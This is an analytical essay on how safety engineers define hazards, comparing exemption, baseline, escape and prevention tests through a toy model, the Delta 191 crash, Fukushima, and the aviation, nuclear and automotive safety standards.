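A definition of hazard can allow for ordinary operation in at least four ways. It can exempt whatever the system has to do, measure danger against a baseline, depend on whether anyone could still avoid the accident, or include only what designers can prevent. Each approach can keep routine flight off the hazard list but gives odd results in other cases.

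### Exempting what the job requires

Leveson and Thomas leave "aircraft in flight" off their list because hazards are conditions to prevent, and nobody builds aircraft in order to prevent flight. Hazards, they write, are "not states that the system must normally be in to accomplish its goals". Combined with the reachable-state variation, their rule becomes:

*A system state that some reachable state of the environment would make sufficient for an accident is a hazard, unless every successful run of the system passes through it.*

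An analyst can apply this at the start of a project, because it requires a goal but no probabilities. It also suits the next step in STPA, where the analyst inverts each hazard into a safety constraint. For example, "aircraft violate minimum separation" becomes "aircraft must satisfy minimum separation". Inverting "aircraft in flight" would require aircraft to stay on the ground.

The twenty-seven-state system is a hard test for this exemption. In it, a crew has to finish an outdoor job without being caught by a storm. The only hazard state under the variation is state 12, in which the job is under way. Every successful run passes through that state, so the exemption leaves the list of hazard states empty.

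Ladkin calls this feature of his system "logically incidental". Some other systems may have a safer way to reach their goals, but many do not. For example, a rocket cannot reach orbit without burning a large amount of propellant close to its own tanks.

A defender of the exemption could describe the dangerous states more narrowly. A launch can succeed without propellant burning outside the engine or the rocket leaving its planned course, so both can go on the list of dangerous states. Similarly, the crew's list could include "working in windy weather" (joint state 122), because some successful runs finish in calm weather.

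This works for the rocket, but it exempts too little in the toy system. Half of all successful runs pass through 121 and five in eight pass through 122 (one in eight passes through both), but neither state is exempt because neither occurs in every successful run. The cruise wouldn't be exempt either if the analyst described the weather in similar detail, since no particular combination of aircraft and weather occurs on every successful flight. The rule exempts too much when the analyst describes states broadly and almost nothing when the descriptions are narrow.

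Whether a state counts as a hazard also depends on the job. Descending below 28,000 feet can count as a hazard for an airliner crossing the Himalayas, because it does not need to fly that low. An airliner bound for Kathmandu has to descend to land, so the exemption removes low flight among mountains from its list of hazards, even though such flights do the most of it.

The exemption is therefore more useful for checking the wording of a hazard list than for deciding what is dangerous. An analyst who finds a required state on the list should replace it with the specific ways that state can go wrong. Whoever decides whether to do the job at all still has to consider the danger that remains when everything goes as planned.

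### Comparing with a baseline

Ladkin's own definition in *Definitions and Terminology* counts only what substantially raises risk. To apply it, an analyst has to fill in two blanks:

*A condition is a hazard if the risk of continuing with it exceeds the risk in a stated baseline by more than a stated amount, while an accident is still not certain.*

With an average flight as the baseline, routine cruise is not a hazard. Choosing a baseline is not always so easy.

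In the toy system, starting the job slightly lowers the risk in calm weather and raises it in windy weather. An analyst who knows that the job has started but doesn't know the weather has to use the average chance of a loss after entering state 12, which is 5/21, or about 24%. Whether this is an increase depends on what it is compared with.

| Baseline | Risk in the baseline | Effect of being in state 12 |
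|---|---|---|
| The system is switched off | 0 | raises the risk from nothing to 24% |
| The same runs, just before the job starts | 3/14 (21%) | raises the risk by a ninth |
| All runs, when the system is switched on | 49/162 (30%) | lowers the risk by about a fifth |

The middle figure, 3/14, is a weighted average of the risks for the two ways of entering state 12. Of the runs that enter it, 3/7 come from 111, where the risk is 7/54, and 4/7 come from 112, where the risk is 5/18. The last baseline is higher because it includes runs that begin with the storm already present.

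All three comparisons are correct, but the baseline in the bottom row would be a poor choice for this crew because it makes working before a storm look like a precaution. Comparing the same operation with and without a condition, as Ladkin does for dangerous failures, avoids this mistake.

A baseline can also drift as people get used to danger. Suppose a safety manager compares each year's risk with the previous year's and investigates only increases of 10% or more. If the risk rises by 9% a year, the manager never investigates, even though after ten years the risk is about 2.4 times its starting level.

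Something similar can happen within an afternoon. On 2 August 1985, Delta Flight 191 flew into a thunderstorm while approaching Dallas–Fort Worth and crashed, killing more than 130 of the 163 people aboard and a driver on a nearby highway. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1986) includes testimony from the forecaster in charge at Fort Worth. About two minutes before the crash, he overheard a colleague taking a call that described the storm as Level 4. He did not issue a warning, because his office had watched several similar storms that day and ground observers had reported nothing severe enough to require one.

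His decision cannot have caused the crash. He estimated that warnings took six to ten minutes to reach their users, and they were meant for people securing aircraft on the ground, not crews in the air. But his reasoning shows how a run of harmless storms can make the next one look ordinary. By the same calculation as for failure-free hours, 20 harmless storms in a row would still leave a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the chance that the next one is violent, assuming it resembles the others.

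Pilots made similar judgements. According to the NTSB, the captain of an American Airlines flight two places ahead of Delta lost about 20 knots of airspeed to wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. He considered this negligible at his height and speed and did not report it. The pilot of the Learjet between them said the storm "looked harmless". Each had a reasonable basis for his judgement, but the Delta crew did not hear about the wind shear.

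Analysts can keep the baseline from drifting by fixing it in advance, for example as an approach in clear air by the same type of aircraft. But a fixed baseline can become outdated. If flying becomes much safer over the next 30 years, a condition could be several times riskier than normal flight and still fall below a threshold based on today's risks. Analysts therefore need to revise the baseline occasionally and deliberately, rather than letting it shift with recent experience.

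### Asking whether an escape remains

A third approach starts from what the operator can still do. Ladkin's example of a child running into the road after a football shows how this works, once it has some numbers. Suppose a driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². A car travelling at *v* metres per second needs

*v* + *v*²/14

metres to stop. The first term is the distance covered during the reaction time and the second is the braking distance. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, the car needs about 28 m. At 30 km/h it needs about 13 m.

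If the child appears 20 m ahead and there is no room to swerve, the slower car stops with almost 7 m to spare. The faster car hits the child at about 37 km/h even if the driver does everything right, so the accident was already unavoidable when the child appeared.

Roboticists call such a situation an inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* defines it as a state from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows. *The region of inevitable collision* notes that the set of these states grows with the square of the speed, as braking distance does. A system without momentum can stop at once, so for it the set contains only the obstacles.

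If a robot knows how every obstacle will move, it can check its own possible trajectories against that future. Nobody knows what a child will do next, so a test for hazards needs a stronger condition:

*A joint state is a hazard if no strategy available to the system would avoid an accident against everything the environment might do within stated limits.*

The mathematics treats this as a game. Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments*, use a function *l* that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in unsafe ones, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a starting state *x* is

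*V*(*x*) = min over *d*, max over *u*, of the lowest *l* along the path

where *u* is the control and *d* is the disturbance, which covers outside influences such as wind and errors in the model of the vehicle. The controller tries to keep the lowest point of the path as high as possible, while an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance to make it as low as possible. The opponent can respond to what the controller has done so far but can't foresee what it will do next. If *V*(*x*) is positive, the controller can always keep the vehicle safe. Otherwise, some permitted disturbance defeats every control.

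The states with *V*(*x*) ≤ 0 form a backward reachable set. A plain backward search gives a larger set because it includes every state from which a loss could follow, even those from which the controller could still prevent it. For example, a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a wall 200 m away is only in the larger set, because it can still stop in time.

Bajcsy and colleagues use the smaller set to protect a robot exploring an unfamiliar place. A planner can steer the robot freely until the robot reaches the boundary of the set, when a safety controller takes over and steers it away. The method treats everything the robot has not yet seen as an obstacle. In their example, a simulated car starts with only 1.5 m of known free space around it, and the safe area grows as its sensors reveal more. Knowing more about the obstacles in advance would also make the method less cautious.

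Their guarantee holds only if the obstacles do not move and the sensors work perfectly within their range, so it would not cover the child. Treating the space behind a parked van as a static obstacle would not make a passing car slow down, because the car's planned path does not go there. The analyst has to add a limit on where and how fast a child could appear, and that limit can determine whether passing the van counts as dangerous.

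If the limits allow a child to appear 5 m ahead at any moment, any speed over about 14 km/h is a hazard by the formula above. If the limits allow a child to appear no closer than 30 m ahead, driving at 50 km/h is safe. But on a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 38 m to stop from 50 km/h, so 30 m is not enough. Changing the assumptions about the environment can therefore turn a safe speed into a hazard, or the reverse, without any change to the car.

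The toy system gives the same result on a smaller scale. Suppose the weather can worsen by up to a certain number of steps, and the crew then chooses one move instead of acting at random. If the weather can't change before the crew acts, the crew can avoid a loss from every state. If it can worsen by one step, a loss is unavoidable only from 122. If it can worsen by two, a loss is also unavoidable from 121. The hazards are then the two joint states that contain the system state 12, as under Leveson's 1995 definition.

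The test therefore requires an analyst to write down the limits. Gleirscher and Kugele (2018), in *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning*, do this for automated cars with an "operational situation", which consists of a set of starting states and a condition that holds throughout the drive. Within that situation, the car should always be able to reach the "safest possible state". They recommend keeping the condition reasonably weak, which is good advice because an analyst could make almost any car pass by assuming that nothing difficult will happen.

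More seriously, the test assumes the operator will make the best available choice. In state 113, the storm has arrived but the crew has not started work. The crew can escape a loss in any weather by calling off the job, so the test does not classify the state as dangerous. But in Ladkin's original system, where the crew chooses at random, about 80% of losses come through this state.

The best reply is to model operators as they really behave. The braking example already does this by giving the driver a one-second reaction time, since a perfect driver would need none. For a machine, engineers can also build a controller that takes over at the boundary, as Bajcsy and colleagues did, which makes the assumption about the best choice roughly true. Human crews are harder to model. If they sometimes continue when they should turn back, the analyst has to add a margin and estimate how often they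 do this to choose its size.

*Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* states that ensuring safety forever is not possible in general, and that most methods for approximating the inevitable collision states either are too cautious or give no proper guarantee. Some roboticists settle for ensuring that the robot will be at rest if a collision occurs. This may be enough for the car and the child, because a child who runs into a stationary car is unlikely to be badly hurt, but it does not help an airliner, which cannot stop in the air.

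### Listing what designers can prevent

A fourth approach is to list as hazards only factors that designers and operators can control or manage, as Leveson and Thomas advise. Their nuclear example therefore lists the release of radioactive material and not the wind. On its own, this criterion excludes too little, because an airline can prevent flight by keeping its aircraft on the ground, so the criterion would not rule out flight as a hazard even though flight is the intended operation.

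Ladkin's distinction between two types of system state helps here. With the names he suggests for them, "hazard" and "pre-hazard", the refinement is:

*A system state is a hazard if the environment alone could complete the accident from there, and designers or operators could have kept the system out of it. It is a pre-hazard if a further change in the system must come first.*

If the crew is part of the system, routine cruise is at most a pre-hazard, because the crew would first have to fail to turn away from a storm. In the toy system, state 12 is a hazard and state 11, the starting state, is a pre-hazard.

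Starting the job is the change that leads from one to the other. Forbidding it altogether would prevent every loss, but also every success. The designers could instead forbid the crew to start in certain weather, leaving the other moves equally likely.

| Rule | Chance of loss | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The crew may start in any weather | 49/162 (30%) | 8/81 (10%) |
| The crew may not start in a storm | 5/81 (6%) | 8/81 (10%) |
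| The crew may start only in calm weather | 1/81 (1%) | 4/81 (5%) |

Forbidding a start in a storm prevents about 80% of the losses and none of the successes, because no run that starts the job in a storm succeeds. Forbidding a start in windy weather as well prevents four-fifths of the remaining losses, but also half of the successes. The first rule is easy to accept, but whether to accept the second depends on how much the job matters, which no definition of hazard can determine.

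These results favour Ladkin's distinction because they depend on what the system can still change, not on how bad a state looks. But he goes a little far in saying that engineers can do little or nothing to mitigate a hazard state once the system is in it. A crew working in calm weather can often finish or leave before a storm arrives. The escape test was designed to examine such cases, where the environment alone could complete the accident but the crew may have time to act first.

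The biggest weakness of this approach is that a hazard can appear or disappear as technology changes. Delta 191 encountered a microburst, which few people understood in 1985. The National Weather Service's *Remembering Delta Flight 191* explains that the agency's radars at the time could measure the intensity of rain but not wind speed. The agency installed Doppler radars, which can measure motion, through the 1990s. On a strict reading, flying into an undetected microburst was not a hazard in 1985 because no crew could reliably prevent it, and it became one when detectors arrived. A hazard list based on this reading would have left out microbursts, the danger that most needed research.

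Leveson and Thomas have a reasonable answer, since they require only some degree of control. A crew in 1985 couldn't see a microburst but could stay away from thunderstorms, so "aircraft approaches beneath a thunderstorm" could have been on the list of hazards. They also write constraints for what happens after a hazard occurs. If two aircraft come too close, for example, something must detect this and prevent a collision. But cruder control also prevents more safe operation. An airport that closed for every storm that might contain a microburst would close for many harmless ones.

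### Four cases

The four tests give the following results for a cruise, a flight among mountains, a takeoff and the approach at Dallas–Fort Worth. "Exempt" means the job requires the condition.

| Condition | Exemption | Baseline | Escape | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise with storms in the region and a working radar | exempt | not a hazard, compared with average flight | not a hazard, if crews can turn away faster than storms develop | pre-hazard |
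| Flight below 28,000 ft over the Himalayas | hazard if crossing, exempt if landing there | hazard compared with cruise at 35,000 ft | hazard only where no climb or turn clears the ground | hazard with a mountain ahead, otherwise pre-hazard |
| Takeoff without the performance to clear terrain | hazard | hazard | hazard once the aircraft can neither stop nor turn away | hazard |
| Approach beneath the storm at Dallas–Fort Worth | hazard, but "final approach" is exempt | hazard compared with clear air, but not with that afternoon's storms | probably a hazard only near the end | hazard |

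For the cruise, none of the four tests implies that flying is a hazard. A dangerous storm still counts as reachable under all of them, which would be hard to deny. The National Weather Service lists 15 US airline accidents from 1960 to 2009 in which weather played a part, eight of them involving thunderstorms. It describes the list as incomplete. The list also leaves out flights that passed storms safely, so it can't be used to calculate the baseline risk.

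The Himalayan case depends mostly on how much the analyst knows about the aircraft's position. Ladkin divides flights by altitude because he assumes nobody knows exactly where the aircraft will go. With a precise position and a good map, the escape test limits the hazard to places where the aircraft can neither climb nor turn in time. Treating all unseen space as an obstacle would make nearly every position a hazard again for a crew in cloud without a map, because the crew cannot use an escape route it doesn't know about.

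The takeoff is the clearest case, but the tests place the hazard at different moments. The crew can safely abandon a takeoff until the aircraft reaches a speed called V1, so an overloaded aircraft facing a ridge still has an escape below that speed. Above V1, it may be unable either to stop on the runway or to climb over the ridge, and the accident is then unavoidable unless it can turn away. The escape test helps a crew decide whether to brake, but it comes too late to help the person planning the flight. Ladkin places the hazard at the attempt to take off, which comes after the performance check that regulations require.

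The official report on the Dallas–Fort Worth crash differs from Ladkin's story, in which a storm grew while a weather observer was briefly away. The radar specialist at Stephenville, about 70 nautical miles away, left his radar for dinner at about 17:35. He watched a monitor while he ate, then helped launch a weather balloon and returned to the radar at about 18:00. Radar photographs taken every four or five minutes show the storm at about Level 1 by 17:52, about Level 3 at 17:56 and 18:00, and Level 4 by 18:04. The crash happened just before 18:06.

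The corrected timeline is less dramatic but still worrying for the escape test. The storm went from weak to strong in about four minutes, less time than it took to deliver a warning. An aircraft approaching at 150 knots covers 10 nautical miles in that time. An analyst who assumed that storms develop more slowly than warnings travel would have set the limits on the environment too tightly, and the approach would have wrongly passed the test.

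Yet the crew could have escaped until late in the approach. The aircraft carried enough fuel to circle for about 20 minutes and then fly to San Antonio. The first officer reported lightning straight ahead 94 seconds before the crash, when turning away was probably still possible. When the controller told the next airliner, five or six miles behind, to go around, it passed through the edge of the storm in about ten seconds and came out safely. Delta's approach would therefore have passed the escape test for most of its length, although the NTSB included the crew's decision to begin and continue it among the probable causes. The other probable causes were a lack of guidance and training on wind shear and of immediate information about it.

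This case is the real-world equivalent of state 113. The danger came from a storm combined with a crew that did not take an available escape. The baseline test identifies this danger if the analyst compares the approach with one in clear air, and the prevention test identifies it because the crew could have waited. The escape test identifies it only if the analyst models what crews do when they see a storm that looks harmless.

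### Which tests work together

Leveson and Thomas already combine the exemption and the prevention test with their worst-case definition. This approach suits the early stages of a project, when nobody has probabilities or a detailed model. Stating limits on the environment would improve it, because "worst case" otherwise includes physically impossible storms.

The escape and baseline tests need more information, but they work well together. The escape test shows where a controller has to intervene, and the baseline test shows how much it matters that controllers sometimes fail to. Gleirscher and Kugele's models can support both. They divide situations into safe, hazardous and mishap regions, connected by actions that increase or reduce the danger, and they can attach a probability to each action. An engineer can search for a route back to safety, then estimate how often the car will succeed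 in taking it.

It is safer to list a condition that any test picks out than to require it to pass every test. Under the stricter rule, the escape test would remove state 113 and the exemption would remove state 12, which together account for every loss in the toy system. The exemption is particularly dangerous as a veto because it can remove a condition that all the other tests identify as a hazard. It is safer to use the exemption after listing, to improve the wording.

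The analyst also has to repeat the comparison after each change to the design. In the original toy system, starting work in calm weather lowers the chance of a loss from 13% to 11%. Once the designers forbid starting in a storm, the risk from waiting in calm weather is 2/27, or about 7%, while the risk from starting is still 11%, so starting work now raises the risk by half.

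## Where aviation, nuclear and road-vehicle rules draw the line

A regulator can't let each manufacturer choose its own definition of a hazard, so industries with strict safety rules have had to specify in writing which states a designer must deal with. They differ in how they treat states that are reachable but improbable.

### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bases its rules for airliner systems on the "failure condition", a condition that affects the aircraft or people and results at least partly from failures or errors. Routine flight, with nothing broken and nobody making a mistake, is therefore not a failure condition, whatever the weather.

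The current guidance, FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets a maximum probability for each level of severity.

| Severity | Highest permitted class | Meaning of the class | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | probable | one or more times in the life of each aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: much smaller margins, possible injuries | remote | several times in the total life of a number of aircraft | 1 in 100,000 |
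| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | extremely remote | a few times in the total life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | extremely improbable | not expected in the total life of all aircraft of the type | 1 in a billion |

The FAA amended its binding rule in *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The rule states probability limits in words, and the guidance gives the numbers. According to the FAA, its terms now match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The numerical limits are approximate because failure data are rarely precise, so a manufacturer can still comply if the calculated probability of a catastrophic condition is as high as about three in a billion.

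The figure of one in a billion goes back to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of them to aircraft systems, which left one in 10 million hours for all system failures. Adding up every failure condition was impractical, so they later assumed that an aircraft has 100 catastrophic ones and gave each an equal share. An older European text, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, describes the number 100 as arbitrary.

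Whether one in a billion per hour means "not expected in the life of the type" depends on the size of the fleet. MathPages, a personal website, uses a benchmark of 10 million flight hours, or 200 aircraft flying 50,000 hours each. The table gives the expected number of catastrophes if each failure condition is exactly at the limit.

| Aircraft of the type | Total flight hours | From one failure condition | From 100 failure conditions |
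|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 million | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 100 million | 0.1 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 500 million | 0.5 | 50 |

The words and the number match well for one failure condition and a fleet of 200 aircraft. They match much less well for the most popular airliner families, since Airbus and Boeing have each delivered more than 10,000 aircraft from theirs.

Lloyd and Tye assumed a smaller fleet in their 1982 book on the European rules. They calculated that 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would suffer one such catastrophe in 30-odd years, which they considered close to "virtually never", according to a passage that a mailing-list member reproduced in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*. For 2,000 aircraft, the same calculation gives one every 20 months. Another contributor pointed out that the limit applies only to aircraft of one type, and that the skies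 were far less crowded when the FAA wrote its earlier guidance in 1988.

The FAA replies that the numbers are not targets for accident rates, and that it has kept them because the actual record remains acceptable. Presumably most failure conditions are well below the limit. The FAA also does not accept a calculation by itself. If experience indicates that a catastrophic failure condition can occur, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough.

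### Failures that count however rare they are

Aircraft designers must assume that any one component or connection can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and must ensure that the failure is not catastrophic. Even a part that fails once in a trillion hours needs a backup if its failure alone would destroy the aircraft.

As a narrow exception, the FAA can accept a failure as "not foreseeable" if every knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not happen. The manufacturer may not use probabilistic methods to make that case. This test is close to Ladkin's idea of a reachable state. The FAA doesn't define plausibility any more exactly than he does, but it specifies who has to be convinced, so a failure stays in the analysis if even one competent engineer seriously thinks it could happen.

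The FAA also limits how long an aircraft may fly with an undetected fault that leaves it one failure away from disaster. In one of its examples, a hidden failure has a 0.4% chance of being present by the time of the next inspection. A second failure, catastrophic if the first is present, occurs on one flight in 4 million. The two coincide on at most one flight in a billion, and each flight lasts two and a half hours, so the combination is within the numerical limit. The design is still unacceptable, because the chance of the hidden failure being present may not exceed 0.1%. A separate limit applies to the probability of the second failure once the first is present. Both limits apply to an intermediate state, much like the critical states in Neogi's method.

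### How weather enters the calculation

If an aircraft is designed to fly in particular weather, such as cloud, the analyst should usually assume it will encounter that weather. For some rarer conditions, the FAA publishes probabilities that a manufacturer can use without further justification.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Standard icing conditions | 1 |
| Icing from unusually large supercooled drops | 1 in 100 per flight hour |
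| The strongest gusts and turbulence in the design rules | 1 in 100,000 per flight hour |
| Icing worse than the aircraft is certified for | no accepted figure |

Without an accepted figure, the manufacturer has to use a probability of one or justify a lower value.

Suppose a device that reduces the load from gusts fails once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft would break up if the strongest design gust, which also occurs about once in 100,000 hours, struck in the same hour. If the two are independent, they coincide about once in 10 billion hours, ten times rarer than the limit allows. But the FAA generally does not accept a single failure that weather can turn into a catastrophe, unless the weather is extremely remote (about one in 10 million hours or rarer) or outside the normal flight envelope. This gust is a hundred times too common, so the manufacturer would need another layer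 of protection or a special justification.

The storm in the argument about routine flight can be more severe than any weather in this calculation. Under the guidance, manufacturers should consider weather that the aircraft can reasonably be expected to meet, and only up to the severity that certification standards and precedent establish. Crews, dispatchers and air traffic controllers are responsible for keeping airliners away from worse storms. But the rule does cover the equipment that helps them, so manufacturers must assess what happens if a windshear prediction system gives false alerts, misleads the crew or stops predicting.

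Some European aviation requirements contain no probability. EASA's general rule on flight controls requires the controls to keep working in any attitude that "could occur" because of operating or environmental conditions, so a designer can't meet it by calculating that an attitude is rare.

Elsewhere the FAA does not use probabilities because nobody can estimate them. Evacuations vary too much for a meaningful figure, so the FAA prescribes features and reliability tests for emergency lighting and some escape equipment. It also considers numerical estimates of crew error infeasible. The analyst may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if they can recognise it and respond without excessive workload. This assumption is generous, although the FAA asks manufacturers to check it with pilots and, in complex situations, with simulator or flight tests.

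### Plant states and practical elimination

Many countries base their own nuclear rules on the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA's standard for nuclear power plant design, last revised in 2016, divides a plant's possible conditions into four main categories.

| Plant state | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | operation within specified limits | running at full power, or refuelling |
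| Anticipated operational occurrence | a deviation expected at least once in the plant's life, which the design keeps from becoming an accident | the turbine shuts down unexpectedly |
| Design basis accident | an accident the plant must withstand, analysed with cautious assumptions | a large cooling pipe breaks |
| Design extension condition | a more severe accident, analysed with realistic assumptions | all normal and emergency AC power fails |

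Nuclear rules give normal operation its own category, so nobody has to argue that it isn't a hazard. The next category, anticipated occurrences, depends on likelihood because it covers events that designers expect during the plant's life. Some national regulators add numerical frequencies, for example by treating any event more frequent than once in 100 reactor-years as an anticipated occurrence.

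Design extension conditions can include a melting core, but not every imaginable accident. Designers must "practically eliminate" conditions that could cause a large release of radioactive material, or a release too early for people outside the plant to protect themselves. They can do this by showing that the conditions are physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. For example, filling a reactor's containment with nitrogen makes a hydrogen explosion there physically impossible, because hydrogen cannot explode without oxygen. The sudden rupture of a reactor vessel is physically possible, so designers must rely on careful manufacture and inspection to make it extremely unlikely.

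A single term therefore covers both unreachable states and reachable states that are improbable enough. Showing that a state is improbable enough requires much more evidence. The world's reactors have operated for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Even if a particular accident had never happened in that time, the record alone would support only a rate below about one in 7,000 reactor-years, at 95% confidence. Designers need physical arguments and models to support a lower rate, and IAEA guidance does not treat a low calculated probability as sufficient on its own.

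Those models can leave out whole classes of events. In 2006, five years before the Fukushima accident, the IAEA's detailed guidance on the quality of probabilistic safety assessments covered only accidents that start inside the plant, from random component failures and human errors, so it did not cover tsunamis. Its 2016 replacement, *Attributes of Full Scope Level 1 Probabilistic Safety Assessment (PSA)*, added external hazards and plants that are shut down or running at low power.

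### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the first four reactors at Fukushima Daiichi on ground 10 m above sea level and the seawater pumps at 4 m. Estimates of the highest tsunami changed several times.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | the 1960 tsunami from Chile, as measured at a nearby port | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | a new method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers | 5.7 m |
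| 2008 | an earthquake like that of 1896, moved south to the sea off Fukushima | up to 15.7 m |
| 2008 | a model of the earthquake of the year 869 | about 9 m |
| 2009 | the 2002 method with newer data | 6.1 m |

The highest estimate followed from a 2002 report by the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion. The report concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including stretches with no record of one. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20% for the whole trench and 6% (about one in 500 per year) for any particular stretch.

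TEPCO's managers received the 15.7 m result in 2008. They doubted its basis, since nobody had recorded such an earthquake off Fukushima, and asked the Society of Civil Engineers to study the matter further. Meanwhile they did not build a higher wall, make the electrical rooms watertight or put spare generators on higher ground. They did not give the regulator the 15.7 m figure until 7 March 2011.

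Four days later, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off the plant's outside power. A tsunami then flooded the area around the first four reactors to a height of 14 to 15 m and disabled their emergency generators and much of their electrical equipment, and the cores of three reactors melted.

The Japanese parliament's commission of inquiry called the Fukushima accident "profoundly manmade" in 2012 and concluded that TEPCO and the regulators could and should have foreseen and prevented it. It blamed their close relationship in particular. A separate government committee, under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, warned that possible things happen and that things people consider impossible happen too. The IAEA's 2015 report criticised a widespread belief in Japan that its nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable, and found that neither TEPCO nor the regulator had acted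 promptly on the higher tsunami estimates.

Courts have been more sympathetic to the people involved. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court found the state not liable for damages. It reasoned that a wall based on the 2008 calculation would probably not have kept out the actual tsunami, which was larger than the calculated one and came from a different direction. In 2025 it upheld the acquittal of former TEPCO executives. The Tokyo High Court also overturned an order that executives pay the company about 13 trillion yen, because it did not think they could have foreseen the tsunami with enough certainty.

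There is a reasonable case that the tsunami was unforeseeable. The official assessment considered earthquakes of about magnitude 8, and a magnitude 9 earthquake releases roughly 30 times as much energy. Its probability estimates carried a low confidence grade, and other experts disagreed with them. A company that rebuilt its plants after every alarming calculation would also spend a lot of money protecting them from disasters that never happened.

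On the other side, TEPCO's own engineers had calculated a height close to the one that occurred. A chance of one in 500 per year is also far too high to ignore in an industry that routinely designs for accidents expected less than once in 10,000 years, although a 15.7 m wave would have been rarer, because that was the highest result calculated. TEPCO also had options short of building a huge wall. At the Tokai No. 2 plant, further south, the operator had raised the wall around its seawater pumps after a new estimate from the local government. The tsunami there rose above the height of the old wall but not the new one. It flooded one of the three pumps for the emergency generators through a section where the work was unfinished, but the other two kept running.

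For the purposes of design, the flood was foreseeable. Nobody had foreseen the earthquake, but TEPCO had already calculated that seawater could rise well above 10 m at the site. A designer needs to know only about the water, because a flooded generator fails regardless of the earthquake's magnitude. The criminal courts were also asking a harder question, whether the warning was definite enough to oblige executives to shut the plant down. Much weaker evidence would justify moving a generator uphill.

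The IAEA's 2016 revision makes safety depend less on estimating the height exactly. The equipment that ultimately prevents a large or early release must have a margin against natural hazards more severe than those in the design basis. Designers must also avoid "cliff-edge effects", where a small change in conditions has a disproportionate result, as happened at Fukushima when the water rose above 10 m.

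### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a car is travelling along a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. Different standards apply depending on what goes wrong in the car.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as the brakes failing just as a pedestrian appears. An analyst rates how severe the harm could be, how easily the people involved could avoid it, and how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous (the exposure).

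| Exposure class | Share of driving time | Or how often the situation occurs |
|---|---|---|
| E0, "incredible" | – | – |
| E1, very low | not specified | less than once a year for most drivers |
| E2, low | under 1% | a few times a year |
| E3, medium | 1% to 10% | once a month or more |
| E4, high | over 10% | on almost every drive |

The three ratings determine how strict the development process must be, from level A to level D. If the brakes fail, the pedestrian could die and nobody could do much about it, so severity and controllability both get the worst rating. An analyst who describes the situation as "driving past parked vehicles in a city" would choose E4, which leads to level D, while one who describes it as "a pedestrian steps out in front of the car" might choose E2, which leads only to level B.

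The car and the street are the same in both descriptions. As with the exemption for intended operation, the result depends on how finely the analyst describes the states. ISO 26262 warns against describing them in so much detail that the level comes out too low. Situations in class E0 need no level. The standard's examples are extraordinary events such as an aircraft landing on a motorway, which is reachable in the ordinary sense because it has happened.

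ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangerous behaviour in cars where nothing has broken. For example, the camera may fail to distinguish a pedestrian's white coat from a white van. The standard calls such a circumstance a triggering condition, because it sets off dangerous behaviour caused by a design limitation. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the car only assists its driver, for instance, the manufacturer has to consider a driver who trusts it too much and is reading a phone when a pedestrian appears.

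The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 covers danger that arises while a car is operating as intended, which aviation's failure conditions mostly leave out. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the manufacturer knows about them. The manufacturer changes the design to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and runs tests to find unknown ones. Nobody can show that no unknown hazardous scenarios remain, so the manufacturer has to set a criterion for acceptable risk and argue that the car meets it.

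IEEE 2846 (2022) covers what an automated car should assume about other road users, including people its sensors cannot yet see. It lists the properties for which a safety model needs reasonably foreseeable limits, such as a pedestrian's maximum speed. But it leaves manufacturers and regulators to set the limits, and their choices can determine whether the car has to slow down.

Suppose the pedestrian becomes visible 2 m to the side of the car's path and needs *T* seconds to reach it. The car takes half a second to react and brakes at 7 m/s². The worst moment for the pedestrian to appear is when the car, travelling at *v* metres per second, is just too far away to get past first, at a distance of *vT*. To stop within that distance, it needs

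0.5*v* + *v*²/14 ≤ *vT*

or *v* ≤ 14(*T* − 0.5). If the manufacturer assumes that pedestrians walk at no more than 5 km/h, *T* is 1.44 seconds and the car may pass the van at 47 km/h. If it assumes that they might jog at 3 m/s, *T* is 0.67 seconds and the limit is about 8 km/h. Two manufacturers could follow the standard and reach these very different speeds. At a sprint of 7 m/s, the pedestrian reaches the car's path before the car has reacted, so no speed is low enough.

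UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires the system to cause no collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Its pedestrian test uses an unobstructed pedestrian crossing at up to 5 km/h, so it doesn't cover one hidden behind a van. The regulation also limits the system to roads where pedestrians are prohibited. For vehicles cutting in from another lane, it offers a model of a competent, careful driver, with fixed values for reaction time and braking, as a guide to which collisions are preventable.

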